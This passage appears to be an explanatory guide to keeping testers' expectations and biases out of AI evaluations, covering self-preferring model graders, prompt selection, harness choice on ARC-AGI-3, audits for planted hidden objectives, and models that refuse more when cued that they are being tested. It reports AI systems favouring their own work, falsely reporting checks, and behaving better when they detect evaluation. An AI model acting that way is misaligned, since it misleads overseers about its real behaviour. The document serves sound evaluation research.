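With only 100 pairs, the 95% range for that 18% runs from about 9% to 27%, which is too wide to correct the scores precisely. The sample is still large enough to establish that the label matters, since a split as uneven as 22 to 4 would arise by chance only about once in 2,000 tests.

Published figures can mean either number. Marioriyad and colleagues describe their shift as the share of verdicts that change, which would be 26% here, but their tables give the difference between the two runs, which would be 18%. The difference is the better estimate of a consistent preference, but it can miss a label's effect when the label shifts verdicts in both directions. If a grader preferred stories about grief when they were labelled "human" and stories about robots when they were labelled "machine", the two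 effects could cancel out, leaving a difference of zero.

### Models that mark their own answers

Language models often grade answers that they or closely related models wrote. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models could recognise their own summaries of news articles and tended to favour them. Models that were better at recognising their own summaries favoured them more.

A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. A strong model that always prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right every time. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises earlier research for failing to separate this explanation from a model's bias towards its own answers.

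One way round this is to ask several models to rank the same answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, which were shown without names and in random order. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did.

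The table shows three of the eight. The ranks follow from the win rates and overall averages that the researchers report.

| Grader | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank the others gave them | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Counting wins would have been a misleading measure of bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of their competitors, but the other models also ranked them best. Qwen ranked its own above only 18.8%, which was still slightly higher than the other models placed them. The gap between the rank a model gives its own answers and the rank the others give them is a better measure, though it is hard to compare between models. The others gave Claude's answers an average rank of about 2.0, where 1 is best, so its gap could hardly have exceeded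 1.0 however biased it was.

Doctors have not finished checking the rankings for Ansari and colleagues, so a model that disagreed with the others about its own answer may sometimes have been right. But the eight models can't all have been right, because ranks from one to eight average 4.5 and the models gave their own answers an average rank of about 3.4.

Hiding the names did not prevent this. When the researchers repeated the ranking of 200 questions with the names showing, the gap fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15. The models may have applied the same idea of a good answer when writing and when marking, without recognising their own work, but the model that marks still has an advantage.

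In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Each of ten models chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200, and all ten then rated the choices on a seven-point scale. Without labels, models did not favour their own choices on average. The researchers found this after allowing for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each grader, and after excluding two graders that used just two neighbouring scores for at least 81% of their ratings. The result fits the idea that the medical graders were responding to something in how the answers were written, though choosing story elements is a very different task from answering a doctor's question.

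The same choices scored 0.43 points higher when the researchers labelled them "your own selection" than when they labelled them as the work of "another language model", whether or not the label was true. All ten models, including the then-current versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, gave higher ratings with the "your own selection" label, so label effects aren't confined to older models. The effect was smaller for research proposals, at 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. But models rated proposals labelled as their own as slightly less feasible, so a label doesn't necessarily raise every mark.

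Models may also favour answers from related models. Ansari and colleagues found a gap of 1.27 places for answers from the same company's models, but this figure includes each model's own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes a cleaner design, in which no grader marks its own answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text, and found a preference for the related model in nine of 12 comparisons between different Qwen-based models. This is suggestive, but if each comparison were a coin toss, at least nine of 12 would show such a preference about 7% of the time.

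A tester should therefore avoid using a grader from the same family as any system in the comparison. If that's impossible, the tester can have several graders from different families mark every answer, then leave out each grader's marks for its own family. This removes bias towards a grader's own family, but not a preference that all the graders share. For example, they may all prefer longer answers. Doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a ranking 1.31 places better, and nobody has established how much of that improvement the extra text justified.

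### Fixing the reference answer

A grader who doesn't know the right answer may reward a confident mistake, so many graders work from a reference answer. This is an exception to the usual rule of blinding, because the grader needs information that must be kept from the subject. The danger is that someone writes or adjusts the reference after seeing the subject's answers.

Suppose the reference answer is "a faulty valve" and the tester's favoured system answers "a worn seal in the valve". The tester may accept this as close enough, but might have insisted on the exact words if another system had given the same answer. Either decision can seem reasonable, and the tester may not notice that such decisions always favour the same system.

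The tester should write the reference answer and the marking rules, including examples of what counts as close enough, before any system answers. If the reference later turns out to be wrong, someone who doesn't know which system would benefit should decide on the correction, and the grader should then mark all the answers again. The tester should also avoid a reference written by one of the competing systems, because its wording may favour that system.

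General marking criteria do not stop models from favouring their own answers. When Ansari and colleagues gave their graders five criteria, including accuracy and completeness, the models favoured themselves by 1.22 places, compared with 1.26 without any criteria. A general question such as "How complete is this answer?" leaves much more to the grader's judgement than a specific one such as "Does it name the valve?" Even detailed rules may not be enough, since *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models still favoured their own work, especially when they recognised it.

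### How to run the marking

Once the rules are fixed, someone who won't be marking gives each answer a random code and removes the system's name, its greeting and any statement about who made it. When Hróbjartsson's team judged the quality of the trials in their review, they similarly blanked out any text, tables and graphs that compared the two sets of assessors, so that the results couldn't influence their judgement.

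Formatting is harder to remove, and a person who uses one system every day may recognise its headings and favourite phrases. The tester can put all the answers into plain text, or have another model rewrite them in one style, as Chae and colleagues did with the research proposals. But rewriting can correct a mistake or introduce one, so someone should compare a sample of the rewritten answers with the originals. Rewriting is also unsuitable if the test measures how clearly the systems write.

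The tester then puts each pair in random order and has the grader mark it again in the opposite order. Random order alone stops position from favouring one system, but it can hide a useless grader. If a grader always chose the first answer, each system would win about half the time and the two would seem equally good. Swapping the order would expose this, because every verdict would change. An answer should count as the winner only if it wins in both positions, and the other pairs can count as ties.

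Some of the items should be blanks that deserve to fail, such as an empty answer, a confident wrong answer and a well-written answer to a different question. The last is particularly useful. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which long medical answers still got high scores after researchers paired them with unrelated questions. As with blank searches for dogs, passing a handful of these checks is only weak evidence that the grader's error rate is low.

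The tester attaches false labels to a small sample of answers and swaps them, as in the example with systems X and Y. This sample should be kept separate from the main marking, which should have no labels. Human graders may remember a pair they have seen, so it's better to show each grader only one version and compare two randomly chosen groups. Graders can agree in advance that some labels may be false, without knowing which.

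A second grader should mark part of the set without seeing the first grader's marks. Hróbjartsson's team excluded trials in which the two sets of assessors could see each other's results, because agreement would then mean little. The tester should count the disagreements and check which system they favour. Two copies of the same model are not independent graders, since they are likely to make the same mistakes.

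After handing in their marks, the graders guess which system wrote each answer. Asking earlier would encourage them to think about authorship while marking. If the blinding works and two systems wrote equal numbers of answers, the guesses should be right about half the time. If a grader gets at least 60 out of 100 right, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, the blinding has probably failed.

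This check is necessary because researchers often say that graders were blind without explaining how. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* looked at 18 trials that relied on assessors' ratings. All 18 reported blinding, but five didn't say how they had maintained it. Removing obvious clues may not be enough. Even when the models had only chosen story elements and written no text, a simple program could tell which of the ten had made the choices in 51% of cases, compared with 10% by chance.

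Correct guesses don't prove that the graders were biased. The program could identify the models from their choices, but the models didn't prefer their own on average. A grader may also guess correctly because one system is better and the grader expected it to be. The tester can't learn much either by checking whether graders gave higher marks to answers they attributed to a favourite system. The guess may have raised the mark, or the grader may have assumed that the best answers came from the favourite. The false labels can separate these explanations because the tester assigned them at random, so they can't depend on how good the answer was.

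## Keeping the evaluator's expectations out of an AI test

A tester can bias an AI test toward the result she hopes for even if she keeps the answers out of every prompt and hides the systems' names from the graders. She still decides how to word the instructions, how many attempts to allow, when to stop, which runs to discard and how to interpret the records. If she makes these decisions after seeing some results, she will tend to look for faults in the disappointing ones and accept the rest. Rosenthal's students, who had fewer choices to make, got worse results from rats they believed to be dull.

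Fear of a result can bias a test just as hope can. A company that would rather not find that its system can do something dangerous may give up after a few failed attempts, while a researcher who wants to publish a warning may keep trying until an attempt succeeds.

### The best of twenty prompts

Suppose a system has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly. A tester writes 20 equally good versions of the instructions and tries each on 100 questions. The scores will differ by luck, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 5 points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring version will score about 50 + 1.87 × 5, or 59%.

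A prompt chosen beforehand would have had only a 4% chance of scoring 59% or more, but the chance that at least one of the 20 prompts would do so is about 60%. A tester who hoped for a high score could report the best prompt, and one who hoped for a low score could report the worst, at about 41%. Their published results would differ by 18 points even though they came from the same runs, no answer leaked, and the marking may have been perfect.

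| Equivalent prompts tried | Typical best score on 100 questions | Typical best score on 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 56% | 52% |
| 20 | 59% | 53% |
| 50 | 61% | 54% |

These figures assume that each answer is an independent coin toss. If a system gets the same 50 questions right however the tester words the instructions, it will score 50% with every prompt, and choosing among prompts won't raise its score. Most real systems fall between these two cases.

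The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another. In the example, the winning prompt would fall back to about 50% on the new questions, while a prompt that was really better would keep its advantage. Scores on the first set aren't enough to identify a better prompt reliably, because even one with a true accuracy of 60% would beat 19 prompts at 50% only a little more than half the time. The tester also has to accept the second score even if she dislikes it, because if she goes back for another prompt, she is choosing on the second set too.

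### Attempts, stopping points and exclusions

A system that solves a task in 5% of attempts will solve it at least once in 20 attempts about 64% of the time. A report that it "solved the task" would then be true but give users little idea of what to expect. For a dangerous task, a single success may be the result that matters. The tester should always give the number of attempts, so that readers can distinguish a system that can solve the task occasionally from one that does so reliably.

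Stopping early is harder to notice. Suppose a tester compares two equally good systems, checks the scores after every 100 questions, and stops as soon as the difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If she checks up to ten times, she will declare a winner about 19% of the time.

Dropping ambiguous questions can inflate a score if the tester looks for them only among the system's wrong answers, even if each exclusion seems reasonable. For example, a system gets 50 of 100 questions right, and the tester rereads the 50 it got wrong. She finds ten of them ambiguous and drops them, which raises the score to 50 out of 90, or 56%. But the questions it got right may be just as ambiguous. If she dropped ten of those as well, the score would be 40 out of 80, or 50%.

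Transcripts, the records of everything a system wrote and did, leave the most room for interpretation. When a system reports running a check it never ran, a reader may see a lie or a mistake, depending on whether they expect deception or competence. Blind marking helps, provided that someone has defined what counts as a lie before anyone opens the transcripts.

The tester can deal with most of these problems by writing a plan before the first scored run. The plan should give the prompts or the method for choosing them, the number of runs, the stopping point, and what counts as a technical failure. Someone who doesn't know the system's answers should decide which questions are faulty. If the tester has a good reason to depart from the plan, she can report the results under both the original plan and the revised one. She should also list every run, including those she abandoned, because readers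 can't allow for runs they don't know about.

### What developers believed about AI

People who use a system can misjudge it as badly as people who test it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on software projects they had known for about five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI.

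| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer |

Programmers know when they are using AI, so this test could not be blind, and the developers also timed their own work. But they expected AI to save time, and any bias from that expectation should have made the AI tasks look quicker, so it is a poor explanation for the slowdown. They couldn't keep the easy tasks for AI, because they listed them all before the tasks were randomly assigned.

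The developers used early-2025 tools, mainly the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Even for those tools, the 95% confidence interval for the increase in completion time was wide, from 2% to 39%. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion than "AI slows down developers". That seems right, because the developers had just done the work and were still wrong about the direction of the effect.

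METR began a second study in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect.

METR called the new data an unreliable signal, mainly because the developers' expectations had affected what it could measure. Some refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Random assignment applied only to the tasks developers submitted,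 so it couldn't correct for the absence of many tasks on which AI should help most. METR therefore thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimates.

A later METR pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids this by giving everyone AI and the same task. Researchers randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measures the advantage of one model over another, not of AI over no AI. But a tester can hide a model's name from its users, whereas she can't hide whether they have AI.

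Surveys are cheaper, but they let expectations affect the results again. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their gains from AI in early 2026. The median answers were a threefold increase in speed and, depending on the question, a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two questions. It could examine public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

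METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have learned from the trial to correct their overestimates, or they may have overcorrected. METR weakly favours the first explanation. Published results can evidently shape expectations too, and a survey can't show which group's expectations are more accurate.

### What outside testers can and can't fix

An outside tester has less reason to hope for a particular result. METR examined data inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), employees had estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before,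 with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

The difference between 12 and 2 shows why a tester should not simply pass on the staff's estimates. It doesn't show that the employees were wrong by a factor of six, because one person's speed is not the same as the company's.

But readers can't check METR's conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR had secured the right to disclose the removal, and any outside tester should insist on the same right. Independence also depends on who controls access, because a tester that needs the company's permission to come back may still have a reason to be gentle.

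### Searching for a planted objective

Outsiders also have expectations, and an investigator who knows what a system is supposed to be hiding can find signs of it almost anywhere. Marks and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in a blind auditing exercise, where teams searched a model for an objective that researchers had planted in it, without being told what it was.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) place that work among studies of "model organisms", models that researchers train to have a particular property in order to study it under controlled conditions. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can check an auditor's findings against it. With an ordinary model, nobody knows whether a hidden objective that an auditor reports is real.

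Suppose an auditor knows that researchers trained a model to flatter people. When she reads a transcript in which it praises a user's poem, she counts the praise as a sign of that training. An auditor who doesn't know about the training may see the praise as ordinary politeness. If he considers many other possibilities and still concludes that the model was trained to flatter, the evidence from the model must have been fairly strong.

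A team that knows every model has a planted objective will keep looking until it finds something, even if it isn't told what the objective is. Dog handlers do the same when they know that every search contains a target. Some of the models should therefore have no planted objective. If the organisers toss a coin for each of eight models to decide whether to plant one, a team that guesses has a 1 in 256 chance of sorting all eight correctly.

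As in a double-blind dog search, the people who deal with the team should not know which models are blanks either.

### Is good prompting a form of cueing?

Many AI developers would say that these controls risk making a test too restrictive. A system may fail because the instructions were unclear, because it had no calculator, or because the software cut off its work. Finding prompts and tools that bring out a system's ability, called elicitation, is a legitimate part of testing. Leaving it out can be dangerous, because a tester who uses only a bare prompt may conclude that a system can't help with an attack when someone with a better prompt could get that help.

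The objection is correct, so a tester needs a way to tell elicitation from cueing. The tester can ask whether the same help would work if the helper did not know the answer. "Work through the problem step by step" passes, since anyone can add it to any question, and so does a calculator. "Look again at the third paragraph" fails if the helper says it only because she knows the answer is there.

Choosing the best of 20 prompts by their scores on the test questions also fails, because the tester needs the answer key to pick the winner, even though none of the prompts contains an answer. Choosing by scores on separate questions passes, and it allows as much elicitation as the tester can manage. When comparing systems, she should spend the same effort on each. Spending a week improving the prompt for her favourite and five minutes on its rival's would give her favourite an advantage even if every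 prompt were legitimate.

### The two scores of GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. When an AI model plays, software called a harness passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the test.

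With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it condenses a long conversation instead of letting it overflow. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
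|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both features work the same way for every game, and someone who had never seen the games could switch them on, so the extra help is elicitation by the test above. A tip in the harness such as "match the key to the door", written by someone who had solved that game, would have been cueing.

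Both headline figures are the best of six scores, so they are open to the same suspicion as the best of 20 prompts. The choice hardly matters for the Provider Adapter, whose six scores all lie between 96.7% and 99.9%, but it matters much more for the Standard harness. The gap between the harnesses is at least 35 points at every level of effort, so it did not come from picking convenient rows.

The history of these features shows how an expectation can start an investigation. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that low scores for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, "puzzled" the company. The company read the records of some games and found that the official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest parts of a long game. With both problems fixed, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to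 38.3%.

Companies probably investigate a surprisingly low score more readily than a surprisingly high one. But OpenAI had found a real fault, at least for anyone who wants to know how the model performs in use, because OpenAI already used both settings in its own products. OpenAI had measured the improvement on public games, but ARC Prize scored Astra on a separate, semi-private set, a control that the best of 20 prompts lacked.

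The scores of 62.7% and 99.9% can both be correct because they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to test what a model can do with its maker's own features. It believes that a future system with general, human-level intelligence should manage without those features, but does not claim that Astra is such a system.

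The error is to compare models using scores from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in The Next Web's own coverage. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites the 99.9% as evidence that the model "saturates" the test, but readers need to know which harness was used to make sense of that claim.

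### When the system can tell what the tester wants

The tester's expectations can also reach the system itself. Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that it is being tested. In a safety test, unlike an arithmetic test, that recognition can be enough to reveal the expected answer. If a tester sends a harmful request to see whether the system refuses, a system that recognises the test can infer that the tester hopes for a refusal. It may then refuse in the test but comply when an ordinary user makes the same request.

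Researchers can measure this by sending the same request twice and changing only the cue that a test is under way. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, testing four models that anyone can download in English and five Indian languages (Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada). They collected 47,880 responses to 199 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones. The language model that judged whether a response was a refusal did not see the cue. The table gives the change in refusals compared with a prompt without a note, averaged over all models and languages.

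| Note added before the request | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Responses are logged to improve the service | +2.5 points | +0.4 points |
| Responses are logged, and an AI safety team reviews them | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| A machine-style tag marks a safety evaluation | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| A sentence states that this is a scored safety evaluation | +13.8 | +3.9 |

With the plainest note, refusals of harmful requests rose in all 24 combinations of model and language, by an average of 14.4 percentage points in the Indian languages and 10.6 in English. Refusals of the harmless requests, which served as blank trials, rose from 6.9% to 11.3% in the Indian languages but by only 1.1 points in English. A safety test in Hindi could therefore make a system look safer and less useful than it is.

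The two notes about logging give the most careful comparison because they differ only in whether they mention a safety team. Mentioning the team raised refusals of harmful requests by 4.6 points. The plainest note had a larger effect, but this is harder to interpret because announcing a safety evaluation is close to telling the model to be careful. A model could follow that instruction without recognising a test for itself, and real tests rarely include such an announcement. The models were also of moderate size, and any reasoning modes were turned off, so the figures may not hold for the strongest systems.

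An experiment with 35 open models suggests that some of the effect has little to do with tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests in their original wording, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real. If models were cautious only because they thought someone was testing them, describing the situation as real should not have reduced compliance too. Any sentence that makes a request sound serious may increase caution.

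Nayan and colleagues also checked whether models recognise tests or just the way testers write. They asked 37 models to tell test conversations from real ones. Given a randomly chosen test and a randomly chosen real conversation, the best model rated the test as more test-like 71% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and people in an earlier study scored 82%.

They then used a set of prompts in which some real requests were laid out like tests and some tests had a casual layout. A real request laid out as an exam question works like a false-information condition, because the layout points to the wrong answer. The best score fell to 62%. One version of Google's Gemma 2 dropped from 68% to 51%, and one of Meta's Llama 3.1 from 64% to 49%. Both were almost always wrong about real requests laid out as tests, so they had mostly been recognising the format.

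This is partly good news for testers, because a format is easy to change. But a system that behaves better whenever a request looks like an exam will still do better in the exam than in use, regardless of what it understands.

Wording seems to matter less in tests of ability. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, the same tasks in exam-like and everyday wording, with the comparisons fixed in advance. The exam-like prompts made its reasoning hundreds of characters longer, sometimes more than a thousand, but improved accuracy little or inconsistently. In programming tasks, they improved the layout of the answer but not the code repair. The exam-like prompts also asked the model to show its work, while the everyday ones asked only for the answer, which may explain the longer reasoning. The accuracy result is therefore more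 informative.

Other researchers have found small effects on behaviour too. Donnelly and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted remarks about being tested into the written reasoning of open models, or removed them. Either change had at most a small effect on the answers. Garg and colleagues cite a study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap in compliance of more than 1%.

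These findings conflict with the rise in refusals less directly than they may seem to. Knecht and colleagues changed what the model's reasoning mentioned, while Garg and colleagues changed the material the model was shown. Models often follow a planted hint without mentioning it, so what a model mentions in its reasoning can easily differ from what influences its answer.

For the same reason, a tester can't rely on a system to mention that it has recognised a test. According to Donnelly and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute compared two versions of Anthropic's model Claude Opus. When asked after an interaction, version 4.5 identified it as a test 12.5% of the time and version 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But version 4.5 brought this up unasked 11.0% of the time, and version 4.6 only 2.3%. A tester who counted only the unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer version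 was less aware of tests. However, asking afterwards may prompt a suspicion that the system did not have during the interaction.

Removing the cues is better. Girit, Hariharan and Shor, whose work appears on METR's *研究笔记* ("Research Notes"), used AI agents to examine 19 tests of whether systems behave as intended and 36 tests of ability. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake. A tester can start from real users' requests, removing private details but keeping the spelling mistakes and untidy files. Someone who doesn't know which requests are tests can then try to pick them out of a mix of real and test requests.

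The tester can also add a plain note about testing to a random half of the requests and compare the results. A large difference means that the system's behaviour depends on such cues, so its score in an obvious test is not a reliable forecast of its behaviour in use. If there is no difference, the system may behave the same whether or not it is being tested, or it may have recognised the test without the note.
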